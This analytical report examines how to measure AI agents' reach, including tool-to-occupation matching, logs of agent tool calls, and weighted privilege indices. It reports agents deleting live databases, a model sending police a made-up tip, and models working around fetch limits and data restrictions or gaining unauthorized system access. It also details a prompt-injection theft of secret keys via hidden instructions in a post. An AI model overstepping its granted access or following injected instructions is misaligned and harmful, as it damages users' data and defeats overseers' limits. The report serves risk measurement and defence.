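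The low score for software developers is more worrying in a measure of what agents can reach. Coding agents deleted the live databases of DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and a Replit customer, yet a tool would count as low-stakes if the model matched it to a software developer's work, and as medium-stakes if the model matched it to a systems administrator's. Stein considers this detailed matching less reliable than the sorting into 12 domains.

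That most action tools are medium-stakes is also less informative than it seems, because the average occupation is already in that band. Stein describes the absolute scores as "meaningless and imprecise" and leaves them off the chart of stakes. But the cut-offs at 50 and 75 rely on those scores, so they are best used to pick out occupations for closer study.

In the same survey, workers also say how serious a hard-to-correct mistake in their job could be. Those answers might suit the purpose better because they cover both the size of the harm and whether someone can reverse it. Stein could repeat the analysis with them, but they would still describe a whole job, and a tool usually handles only a small part of one.

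### From the job to the tool

A job's score can overstate the stakes of a tool matched to it. Stein observes that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support the less consequential tasks in those occupations. For example, a medical tool may process images but not authorize prescriptions. If the model matched an image-processing tool and a prescription-authorizing tool to a family doctor's work, both would score about 100.

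The score can also be far too low. A tool matched to a typist's work counts as low-stakes even if it can delete every document in a company's shared folder. Stein's example of bulk grading counts as low-stakes too, although one faulty call could change the marks of a whole class.

The inference works better in finance, because moving money is often the consequential part of the job. Even there, a tool that checks a share price can get the same score as one that sells the shares. Stein reduces this problem by looking only at action tools, but those still include both a tool that renames a portfolio and one that sells everything in it.

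*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* provides more direct evidence that a server's field doesn't reveal its abilities. Two of the researchers sorted the 100 servers by application. Separately, they used a language model to sort the servers' 1,856 tools by function and checked the categories by hand. Database access made up 7.1% of the tools, file access 6.1% and running commands 5.0%. The study found these sensitive abilities across different types of server, not just developer tools.

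An index limited to finance and healthcare servers could therefore miss a design server that runs commands on the user's computer. However, the study's categories don't separate reading a file from deleting it, so they show where sensitive access occurs but not how much damage it could do.

A domain can still add information that a list of operations lacks. Tools with the same name may delete a shopping list or a record of a patient's allergies. MCPacific's capabilities are more useful here than its domains, because each combines an operation with the kind of resource it affects. But the capabilities aren't scored for stakes, so someone would have to decide which of the 58,915 are dangerous.

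### Tools that complete a whole task

Stein's method matches each tool to the closest task, even if the resemblance is slight. Cohere's stricter test counts a tool only if it carries out a whole task from the same database, and 2.6% of tools passed.

Those tools, about 18,000 of them, cover 1,380 tasks, or roughly 15% of the recorded work that software could perform. Stein's looser matching found at least one tool for 2,060 tasks, in a collection about a quarter of the size. The difference gives some idea of how often a tool resembles a task without performing it.

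Most of the tools that failed still relate to familiar work. Cohere found 693 groups of tools that handle fragments of a task and 411 groups that combine parts of several tasks. For example, tools for managing meeting transcripts collect, organize and analyse them, but the database treats these as separate tasks. Such tools fail the test because they do too much to fit one description, so failing doesn't mean a tool is weak or harmless.

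Cohere also ranked the tasks within each of 178 occupations from the most routine to the most specialized. Tools tended to reach the specialized tasks in healthcare and computing, and more routine tasks in legal and production work. The number of tools for an occupation was unrelated to whether they reached its routine or specialized tasks.

The healthcare result, which rests on only five occupations, doesn't necessarily contradict Stein's observation that medical tools avoid the most consequential tasks, because specialized work isn't always high-stakes. Cohere found 143 matching tools for clinical data managers, whose work takes considerable expertise but doesn't normally include prescribing drugs. Neither a measure of expertise nor an occupation's score can replace a measure of consequence.

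Cohere found no tools for 419 of the 923 occupations in its analysis. Internal company tools missing from public directories could fill some of those gaps. General-purpose tools can also affect people in these occupations without performing any of their recorded tasks. Even if nobody has built a tool for roofing, an agent with access to a roofer's browser could cancel the week's bookings or pay the wrong supplier.

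## How much of the power they are given do agents use?

Agents seldom use the most dangerous powers they have. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied nearly a million tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But agents make so many calls that 0.8% is still a lot of actions, and we can learn little from past calls about powers that agents haven't used yet.

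### Nearly a million calls, scored from 1 to 10

In February 2026, Anthropic published its analysis of 998,481 tool calls, drawn at random from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same session, so it studied each one separately. Claude did the scoring:

1. It read each call in context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.
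2. It scored the risk from 1, if nothing bad would follow from a mistake, to 10, if the action could cause substantial harm.
3. It scored the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10. An agent that follows explicit human instructions gets a low score, and one that operates independently gets a high score.

Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each one. These are some of the clusters with the highest risk or autonomy:

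| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised code that steals credentials | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
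| Checking that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Retrieving medical records scores twice as high for risk as trading cryptocurrency, although retrieval only reads data and trading moves money that may be impossible to recover. A measure based only on whether tools read or act would reverse that ranking. Claude considered the whole context, so it could account for the sensitivity of a patient's file. It may also have treated many of the trades as small or simulated.

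The averages can hide dangerous calls. If 90 trades in a cluster score 1 and the other ten score 10, the average is only 1.9. Anthropic also gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score and treats the scores as a way to compare actions, so a risk score of 4.4 means little by itself.

Claude also judged whether each call had safeguards and whether anyone could reverse its effect:

| What Claude identified | Share of calls | Calls in the sample |
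|---|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% | About 799,000 |
| A human involved in some way | 73% | About 729,000 |
| An irreversible effect, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% | About 8,000 |

The 73% is probably too high. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a call as having one when it didn't. At least a quarter of the calls seem to have had no human involved, unless somebody reviewed the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

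Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 8,000 irreversible calls had no human involved. If human involvement was as common for these calls as for calls overall, about 2,200 had none. It would be sensible for developers to require approval for irreversible actions in particular, and if they do, the number could be much lower.

Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who may bring more of the complex tasks, give agents more freedom.

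### Limits of the sample

The study covers a single provider between late 2025 and early 2026, so it may not describe agents built on other companies' models, or even today's agents built on Claude. Anthropic also couldn't tell which actions were real. It believes many of the credential thefts were security tests, and it doesn't know whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades.

Long coding sessions also strongly affect the percentages, because the sample consists of calls, not agents. Suppose a coding agent reads and edits files 198 times, while a customer-service agent looks up an order and emails the customer. The email is the only irreversible call, so 0.5% of the calls are irreversible even though half of the agents made one. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample. If all the irreversible calls came from the other half, about 1.6% of the calls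 in that half would be irreversible.

Because irreversible calls are so rare, small errors in Claude's labels can greatly change their estimated share. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 8,000 calls with that label would be mistakes. If it correctly labelled only half of the irreversible calls, the true share could be around 1.6%. Anthropic compared the labels with internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the customers' calls.

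Scoring calls one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. Model Context Protocol describes an attack in which researchers put malicious instructions in a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through a calendar server and followed the instructions using a tool that runs code. Reading a calendar would normally get a low risk score, but here it let the attacker take control.

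### Why 0.8% and 65% can both be right

Stein found that action tools account for 65% of monthly downloads, while Anthropic found that only about 0.8% of calls were irreversible. These figures are compatible because Stein estimates which tools people install, while Anthropic counts the calls agents made. Anthropic's category is also much narrower, since some actions, such as editing a file, can usually be undone.

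Suppose a server offers 20 tools, 13 of which can change something. An agent makes 1,000 calls through it:

| Type of call | Calls |
|---|---|
| Reading files and records | 680 |
| Editing files and records that someone can restore | 312 |
| Emailing customers | 8 |

For one agent on one day, action tools made up 65% of the tools on the server and received 32% of the calls, and 0.8% of the calls were irreversible.

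The 0.8% figure depends on the assumption that people can restore what agents edit. Restoring it often requires backups, and Claude may not have been able to tell from the call whether any existed.

### What two companies' logs show

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, reports that agents make more than five million calls to its MCP server every working day, and that nearly a third of these calls write data. That is roughly 1.6 million changes a day, such as creating a work item or updating its status. This share of writes is much higher than in the research runs of *IdeaTrail*, where agents used writing and editing tools for under 10% of calls.

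Atlassian presents the writes as proof that agents are "doing the work", but it doesn't separate harmless changes from damaging ones. Adding a comment and overwriting a project plan each count as one write. The company also reports that 44% of the server's users are outside software teams, so the data covers more than programmers and their coding tools.

Sanity, whose software stores and publishes website content, logged 1.46 million agent calls between September 2025 and April 2026, as monthly calls grew 70-fold, from 7,400 to 521,000. *Agents leave receipts. We read 1.46 million of them* (Aghajani, Melvær and Requena) reports that 91% of the activity was querying, editing and publishing. A measure of reach needs to separate these activities, because a query changes nothing, while thousands of people may read an article that an agent publishes by mistake before anyone takes it down.

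The other calls include some of the largest jobs. Moving content from an older system accounted for 3% of calls and translation for 2%, but Aghajani and colleagues estimate that each migration replaces weeks of engineering work. The share of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent changes.

Use is also very uneven. Eight percent of Sanity's users produced 68% of the activity, which works out to about 1,000 calls for each heavy user and 40 for each of the others. An average would therefore describe very few users. The most active user was a content marketer.

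Since March 2026, Sanity's server has also asked agents to explain the goal of each call. One agent wrote that it was publishing 20 blog posts it had moved from WordPress. These notes could help an investigator distinguish a planned migration from an accident, but agents write the notes themselves, so a hijacked agent could give an innocent explanation.

Both companies sell the products they describe and chose which numbers to publish. Sanity acknowledges that its users had already connected AI to their content, so they are not typical of the market. Neither company reports how many calls went wrong or how many changes someone later had to reverse.

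### How seldom people switch powers off

GitHub's read-only mode lets people use its tools without allowing the agent to change anything. Only about 17% of users switch it on, according to Model Context Protocol, so most leave the write tools available whether or not they need them. Some of these users may limit the agent in other ways, such as giving it a read-only token or telling the host to ask before each change, and others need the agent to edit code.

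People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default. In Anthropic's data, newer users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. That may be an efficient way to supervise programming, where a person can test the result before using it, but it offers much less protection against actions that take effect immediately. The PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds, too quickly for most people to notice the command and stop it.

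The longest stretches of unsupervised work are also getting longer. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that the models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. An agent's use of its powers can therefore grow quickly without any change to the model, its tools or its credentials.

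### A false tip and other unintended actions

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police page with a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

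Whoever wrote the model's instructions had clearly thought about what could go wrong, but missed one risk. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains.

The tip did little damage. A spam filter flagged it and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police learned about it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later, and they then found it in the website's records. If the filter had missed it, detectives might have spent time on a witness who didn't exist.

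A measure based on credentials handles this case poorly. The agent needed no password or token because the form is on a public website where people can share information about unsolved killings. Ordinary web access was enough to let it contact the police. A list of its integrations would have included a web tool, and Anthropic's own instructions show how hard it is to specify in advance everything an agent should not do with such a tool.

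Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour:

| What Claude did | How it went beyond the access people intended |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | It gained a power that nobody had granted |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | It used an open form for a purpose nobody intended |
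| Got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee | It reached data it was not supposed to have |
| Used web-address shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool | It reached pages the tool was meant to block |

The last case shows that even a tool for retrieving web pages may have weaker limits than its developer believes. Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped, and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

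Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed. Readers therefore can't tell from the report how often agents misuse their access. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such misuse.

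More serious incidents show how much the rate depends on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

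Four in 481 million is a tiny rate, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with attacking computers, and a low average across all tasks can hide worrying behaviour in one kind of task. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

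### Should a measure follow use or power?

Measuring use is worthwhile because it can distinguish agents that a measure of power puts in the same class. Nearly every coding agent falls in the most dangerous class because it has a command line, whether it mostly reads files or regularly deletes servers. Records of use also show when agents start doing riskier work. Tests before a model's release can't reveal this, so Anthropic recommends more monitoring after release.

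The main difficulty is that harm doesn't rise in proportion to the number of calls. Suppose an agent makes a million calls, 8,000 of them irreversible. One in a thousand of the irreversible calls goes wrong and costs 10,000 euros, while one in a hundred of the rest goes wrong and costs one euro. The irreversible calls then cost 80,000 euros in total and the others 9,920 euros, so less than 1% of the calls cause 89% of the losses.

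Records of use can also miss rare actions. If an action doesn't occur in a random sample of n calls, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For Anthropic's sample of nearly a million calls, that is about three in a million. At that rate, a service with Atlassian's five million calls a day could have about 15 such actions every day.

Past use is an even worse guide once an attacker is involved, because the attacker chooses which powers to use. Anthropic warns that an overly permissive tool can let someone exploit even a well-trained model. Past use can also mislead when an agent makes a mistake. A log of how people had used the PocketOS token would probably have contained nothing alarming until the agent deleted the database.

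Actual use is therefore the better basis for estimating how often ordinary mistakes will happen, but low use shouldn't reduce the weight given to a power that could do great harm. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a credential needs to know the worst the agent could do with it, even if no agent has ever done it.

Records of use can help whoever sets an agent's permissions decide which ones to remove. If an agent has had permission to delete customer records for six months and has never used it, removing that permission should barely affect its work. The exceptions are permissions kept for emergencies, such as restoring a backup or cancelling a booking.

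## Can the different privileges be combined into one measure?

An agent's privileges can be combined into one score by giving each a weight and adding up the weights. However, how agents rank often depends on the weights, and there is no established way to choose them. Security engineers have worked on this problem since at least 2003, when Microsoft published scores for how much of each version of Windows was open to attack.

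### Three earlier scores

A system's attack surface is the set of features an attacker could try to use, whether or not they contain a flaw. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, explains how his team at Microsoft scored it:

1. They looked through old vulnerabilities for the kinds of feature that attackers use. For Windows they found 17, including open network connections, services that run by default and accounts with administrator rights.
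2. They gave each kind a weight, from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one.
3. They counted the instances on a running machine and added up the weights.

The score is therefore a weighted count:

score = Σ w(i), summed over every instance i

Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and its successor, Windows Server 2003, scored 173.9. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing) extended the list to 20 features and published the weights. Each background service adds 0.4 to the score, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A service that does both scores 2.1, while six services that do neither score 2.4 in total, so the six count as the bigger exposure.

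The validation mostly compared the scores with what people already believed. The scores agreed with Windows 2000's reputation for being more secure than Windows NT 4.0, and with anecdotes about which machines caught the Code Red and Nimda worms. Howard and his co-authors also applied Microsoft's security checklists to two versions of Windows, and both scores fell. This was almost guaranteed, because the checklists involve disabling services and deleting accounts, and the score counts both.

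Their figures also contain a result that counts against the score:

| Configuration | Score | Vulnerable to Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 with web server, default | 598.3 | Yes |
| Windows NT 4.0 with web server, locked down | 395.4 | No |
| Windows 2000, default | 342.2 | Yes |
| Windows 2000, locked down | 305.1 | No |

Within each Windows version, the safer configuration has the lower score. But the default Windows 2000 machine scores lower than the locked-down NT 4.0 machine, even though only the Windows 2000 machine could catch the worm. One worm is a narrow test of a score meant to cover many kinds of attack, but the result supports Howard's warning that the scores are meaningful only for comparing similar products.

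Manadhata and Wing refined the idea in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They divide the damage an attacker could do through each feature by the effort needed to reach it:

ratio = damage potential / effort

Manadhata and Wing estimate damage potential from things like the privileges a program runs with, and effort from the access rights an attacker would need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool for deleting records has a damage potential of 10. If anyone on the internet can call it, the effort might be 1, so the ratio of damage potential to effort would be 10. If the caller must first log in, the effort might be 5 and the ratio 2.

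They tested the method more thoroughly than Howard's team had. They applied it to pairs of competing mail and file-transfer servers, surveyed system administrators, analysed Microsoft's security bulletins and checked whether security patches tended to reduce the measured surface. This evidence supports their choice of factors more than any particular score, because an analyst still has to decide how much worse one privilege is than another.

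The effort term also makes sense mainly for outsiders trying to take control of an agent. It is little help in measuring the risk of an agent's own mistakes, because an agent that already holds a cloud credential needs no effort to delete the wrong database.

The Permission Creep Index came closer to measuring what an agent's credentials allow. It began at CloudKnox, a security company whose product Microsoft later adopted. According to eWeek, CloudKnox compared how many privileges an account had with how many it used. Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* describes a score from 0 to 100 that combines two ingredients:

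- high-risk permissions that the account has but doesn't use, such as permission to change or delete information
- the number of resources the account can reach.

Scores up to 33 are low, scores from 34 to 67 are medium, and higher scores are high. Microsoft's documentation gives no equation for combining the two components and reports no test of whether high-scoring accounts later caused more damage.

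The index's emphasis on unused permissions makes it a poor measure of how much damage an account can cause, although Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* describes it as one. Suppose two agents can delete the same 500 databases. The first never deletes anything, while the second deletes old test databases every day. The first would probably get the higher score because its permission is unused. Yet both could destroy the same data, and the second has far more opportunities to make a mistake. The index is better suited to finding permissions that an owner can safely remove.

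Microsoft retired the product in November 2025 and has since begun removing the index from Defender for Cloud, its cloud security service, in an update meant to give clearer guidance and reduce noise. Companies retire products for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the index failed.

### Two grants with no smaller one

Any index puts agents in a single order from least to most powerful. Mathematicians call this a total order, because it ranks every pair. The authority in credentials forms only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Xu compares grants by the operations they authorize:

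F is smaller than G if A(F) ⊂ A(G)

Grant F is smaller than grant G if G allows everything F allows and more. Permission to read a calendar is smaller than permission to read and edit it. Permission to read a calendar and permission to send mail are incomparable, because each allows something the other doesn't.

Incomparable grants can also compete for the same job. Suppose an agent has to read descriptive information about a project in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large collections of data. Either of two scopes is enough:

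| Scope | Operations authorized | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bigquery" | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| "cloud-platform.read-only" | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The first reaches fewer operations but can change more. The second is Google's read-only credential, although Xu still counted 61 operations it can reach that change something. Xu identified these mainly from the type of web request each uses, so some may be harmless.

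Neither the "bigquery" scope nor the read-only scope contains the other, and no smaller grant would be enough. A company worried about leaks might prefer "bigquery" because it reaches fewer services, while one worried about deleted data would probably prefer the read-only scope. Someone has to decide which risk matters more, because that can't be determined from the table of permissions.

Xu used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to measure how often this happens. A program generated tasks from the tables, such as performing every operation on one kind of resource, and found all the smallest grants that would be enough for each task. In Microsoft Graph, the system through which apps reach Microsoft 365 accounts, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had no unique smallest grant, depending on which of three types of access was used. The highest figure is based on only 24 tasks.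 For Google's resource tasks, the share was 3.2%.

Xu attributes the gap to Google's finer scopes. A service can often remove the ambiguity by adding a scope. For example, Google could offer one that covers only the operations the two BigQuery scopes share, which would be narrower than both and still enough for the task. Much of the difficulty of ranking grants therefore comes from which scopes companies choose to offer.

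Smallest grants for the same task can differ widely in how many operations they reach. One grant that lets an agent edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel reaches 6 operations, and another reaches 265. Both are smallest grants in Xu's sense because neither contains the other, so an agent could follow the rule of least privilege and end up with either.

These tasks came from the structure of the tables, not from records of agents at work, so the percentages don't show how often real agents face such a choice. Nearly 97% of Google's tasks do have one smallest grant, which is more encouraging than the BigQuery example suggests.

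But building an index of agents' reach is harder than choosing a grant for one task, because it involves comparing integrations such as a mailbox and a payment service, which usually have no operations in common. When Xu compared all pairs of permissions within Microsoft Graph, about 99.7% were incomparable in the two main types of access, mostly because they covered unrelated areas. The 3.2% and 33.3% are therefore far too low as estimates of how often an index would need weights to rank two integrations.

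### Levels from one to four

A common shortcut is to rank every permission on a single scale of privilege. FORTIS, a test of whether agents take more privilege than they need, uses five levels: observing, reading, modifying, executing, and bulk or administrative work. Its collection is built so that each task has one correct lowest level. Microsoft gives nearly every Graph permission a level from 1 to 4.

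Xu found two permissions at level 4 that differ greatly in reach. Either lets an app list and create permission grants:

| Permission | Endpoints reached | Microsoft's level |
|---|---|---|
| "Directory.ReadWrite.All" | 355 | 4 |
| "DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All" | 11 | 4 |

An endpoint is an address where a service accepts a particular kind of request. By this measure, the first permission reaches 32 times as much as the second, but the level does not reflect this difference.

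Microsoft may still have been right to rank both permissions at the top. The narrower one lets an app grant permissions, so an agent with it may be able to extend its access well beyond those 11 endpoints. Counting endpoints would make this permission look almost harmless. The example shows that both measures have weaknesses.

Microsoft's scale is also coarse, with only four levels, so many ties are inevitable. In the two main types of access, it gave the same level to 67.4% and 74.4% of the incomparable pairs of smallest grants, but also to about 61% of pairs in which one grant plainly contained the other. Ties were even more common under Xu's reconstruction of the FORTIS ladder, which rated 90.7–98.7% of Google's incomparable pairs equal, depending on how it assigned the steps.

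Xu then scored the grants on four separate measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services reached, and whether the grant includes any administrative power. Two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders in 28.7% of Google's incomparable pairs, and in 23.4% and 15.7% of the pairs in the two main types of Microsoft access. For these pairs, changing the weights given to the measures can change which grant counts as larger.

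The same result offers some support for an index. In the remaining pairs, roughly 71% to 84% of the total, no two measures disagree about which grant is lower. Apart from a couple of exact ties, one grant in each pair is therefore lower on at least one measure and no higher on any other. An index with any positive weights would rank that grant lower, so two people with very different priorities could still agree on how to rank these pairs.

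That agreement covers only these four measures. None of them includes how much money an agent can move, whether somebody can reverse its actions, or how sensitive the data are. Each added measure could rank two grants in the opposite order from the others.

### A small index with invented weights

Suppose someone wants to compare two catalogues of tools. Catalogue X has 40 lookup tools. Catalogue Y has three tools, which send email, administer a cloud account and make payments. The weights below are invented:

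| Tool | First weights | Lower weights | First weights, cloud credential made read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lookup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sending email | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Cloud administration | 50 | 15 | 2 |
| Payment | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total for X** | **40** | **40** | **40** |
| **Total for Y** | **80** | **30** | **32** |

Catalogue X has 40 tools and catalogue Y has 3, so X ranks higher by a simple count. Under the first weights, Y's total is twice X's. Under the lower weights, X has the higher total for the same two catalogues, even though every tool in Y still weighs at least five times as much as a lookup.

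In the last column, someone has replaced the cloud credential with a read-only one, so Y's total should fall. But placing Y below X is much harder to justify, because an agent using Y can still send money and email to strangers. The weight of 2 may also be too low, because a cloud account's logs can contain passwords.

With email weighted at 10 and payment at 20, Y ranks above X only if cloud administration has a greater weight than ten lookups combined. Most people could easily decide whether an agent that can delete a company's servers is more dangerous than one with ten weather tools. But the index requires an exact weight for cloud administration relative to a lookup, and whatever that weight is, an agent with enough weather tools will rank above the one that can delete the servers.

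Counting tools overstates what an agent can do when some of the tools are duplicates. An agent with 40 tools that all look up the same weather can do no more than it could with one. An index should therefore add up distinct capabilities, counted separately for each account the agent can reach.

Taking the largest weight in each catalogue avoids the problem of accumulating lookups:

| | Largest weight in X | Largest weight in Y |
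|---|---|---|
| First weights | 1 | 50 |
| Lower weights | 1 | 15 |
| Cloud credential made read-only | 1 | 20 |

Y ranks higher throughout, and would do so under any weights that put at least one of its tools above a lookup. This is useful for finding agents that need close supervision, but most changes to an agent leave its score the same. Under the first weights, Y scores 50 with or without its payment tool, so an owner who removed its access to the company's bank account would see no improvement in the score.

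A compromise is to square each weight before adding. X then stays at 40, while Y gets 3,000, 350 and 504 in the three cases. Removing the payment tool would also lower Y's score. But squaring is just another way of choosing weights, since it changes the cloud tool from 50 to 2,500 and the payment tool from 20 to 400. It makes the ranking harder to overturn but gives no reason to think those numbers are right.

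Using expected loss would give the weights a clearer meaning. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake with a tool that costs 10,000 euros, the tool adds 100 euros to the total. This approach suits payment tools fairly well. For most other tools, nobody knows the probability, and people would disagree about how to value harms such as a leaked medical record in euros. Howard and colleagues chose relative scores partly to avoid assigning probabilities to attacks.

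### Why harmless tools can be dangerous together

Adding up the risks of individual tools works only if each tool adds the same risk regardless of what else the agent can do. Model Context Protocol provides a counterexample, which the software developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". An agent becomes vulnerable to data theft if it can read private data, takes in content that an outsider may have written, and can communicate with the outside world.

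Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, show how such a theft works. A user asks an agent for the latest social media posts about a security conference:

1. The agent searches for posts. One contains hidden instructions, presented as a routine diagnostic check.
2. The agent follows them and opens a settings file on the user's computer, which contains secret keys.
3. The agent emails the file to the attacker.

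The attacker doesn't need direct access to the user's computer or a malicious server. All three tools work as their developers intended. The attack succeeds because the language model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the text it reads. If the host runs tools without asking for approval, the user may see only the search results they wanted.

Suppose searching posts has a weight of 1, reading files has 2 and sending email has 10. One agent with all three tools scores 13. Three agents with one tool each also score 13 in total, but none of them can carry out this theft alone. Adding the weights therefore doesn't account for the danger of giving one agent all three tools.

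Taking the largest weight doesn't help either. Catalogue X contains only lookups, none with a weight above 1, but two of them might be enough to steal data. If one opens private documents and the other fetches any web address, an attacker could use a web page to instruct the agent to read a document and then send its text to the attacker by requesting an address that contains it.

Tools that could be used in such an attack seem fairly common. Zhao and colleagues examined more than 12,000 tools and judged that about 9% could be useful in one. Over a quarter of the servers had at least one of these tools. A server with such a tool may not be dangerous by itself, but users often connect several servers to the same agent, and each may supply a different part of the attack.

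A public registry can't show which tools people use together. Model Context Protocol therefore treats the risk of combining tools as a property of the session, meaning everything connected to the agent at one time. A tool that searches email may be fairly safe in one session but used in a theft in another.

An index could include a penalty for the combination:

score = Σ w(i) + b × c

Here c is 1 if the session has all three powers and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the penalty. Checking every possible set of tools would quickly become unmanageable, since twenty tools form 1,140 sets of three. It is much easier to record whether each tool reads private data, brings in untrusted content or can send data out, and then check whether the session includes all three powers.

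Even with these records, somebody has to choose the penalty b. If b is small, enough lookups will outweigh it. If it is very large, almost every office assistant that reads email will get a similar score, because a mailbox contains private data and messages from strangers, and the assistant can usually reply. A yes-or-no warning would be more useful than a penalty, and a host can act on it directly, for example by asking the user before anything leaves the session.

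Other combinations of privileges need their own checks. Permission to delete a database is much more dangerous if the same credential can delete the backups, as at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. A sum can also overstate risk by counting the same power twice, such as when two scopes both permit reading the same calendar. Xu avoids this by taking the union of what the scopes allow.

Howard and colleagues found the same weakness in their own score. The score added the weight of an open network connection to the weight of the program behind it, but ignored how the two were connected. A connection to a program with administrator rights therefore counted the same as a connection to one with an ordinary user's rights, although the first is more dangerous. They accepted this so that they could measure each category separately.

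### One score or a list of counts

The alternative to an index is a profile, which reports several counts without adding them up. For the two catalogues, a basic profile would be:

| Number of tools that can | X | Y | Y with read-only cloud access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only read | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Send messages to outsiders | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Administer cloud infrastructure | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Make payments | 0 | 1 | 1 |

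The profile shows that when someone changed the cloud credential, Y lost its power to administer the account and gained a way to read from it. The index's fall from 80 to 32 shows only that something improved, and the size of the fall depends on invented weights.

Howard and colleagues preferred separate counts for much the same reason. They considered it more precise to say that one system is safer because it runs fewer services by default than to say it is safer because its overall score is lower. They also pointed out that two systems can have the same score for opposite reasons. A system with many open connections and no weak accounts may have the same total as one with many weak accounts and no open connections, even though the two need completely different repairs.

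Manadhata and Wing kept separate totals for programs' entry points, communication channels and data, and Xu recommends reporting all four of his measures side by side. Additional information can also distinguish grants that a single scale treats as equal. For example, Microsoft marks which Graph permissions need an administrator's consent, and that marker differed in 90 pairs of smallest grants at the same level.

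Xu's tests with six language models suggest that even simple counts can improve decisions. Each model chose between several minimal grants for a task. When the models saw only the grants' names, they picked the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. This rose to 79.9% when Xu added the number of operations each grant authorized. The share of choices that another option matched or beat on all four measures fell from 32.3% to 12.9%. The tests don't show whether people who approve permissions would benefit as much.

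The improvement came from adding a single number, so it could also support using an index. An index is much easier to follow over time. Microsoft told customers they only needed to watch the Permission Creep Index to monitor how accounts used their permissions. A manager responsible for thousands of agents can't compare thousands of tables by eye, and a score at least provides an order in which to investigate the agents.

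A score can also give developers a target. Howard's score showed the Windows team roughly how much they had reduced default exposure between two versions. That comparison was reasonable because both versions did similar work and the team used the same list of features. A company could track one agent in a similar way by keeping the score's weights fixed and calculating the score before and after each change to the agent's permissions.

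Setting a target for the score gives developers a reason to manipulate it, though. Howard warned that a developer could lower the score by putting several functions behind one entry point. Similarly, a company could replace an agent's 50 narrow cloud tools with a single command line and report a much lower total, although the agent could now do more. Counting what the agent's credential authorizes would prevent much of this.

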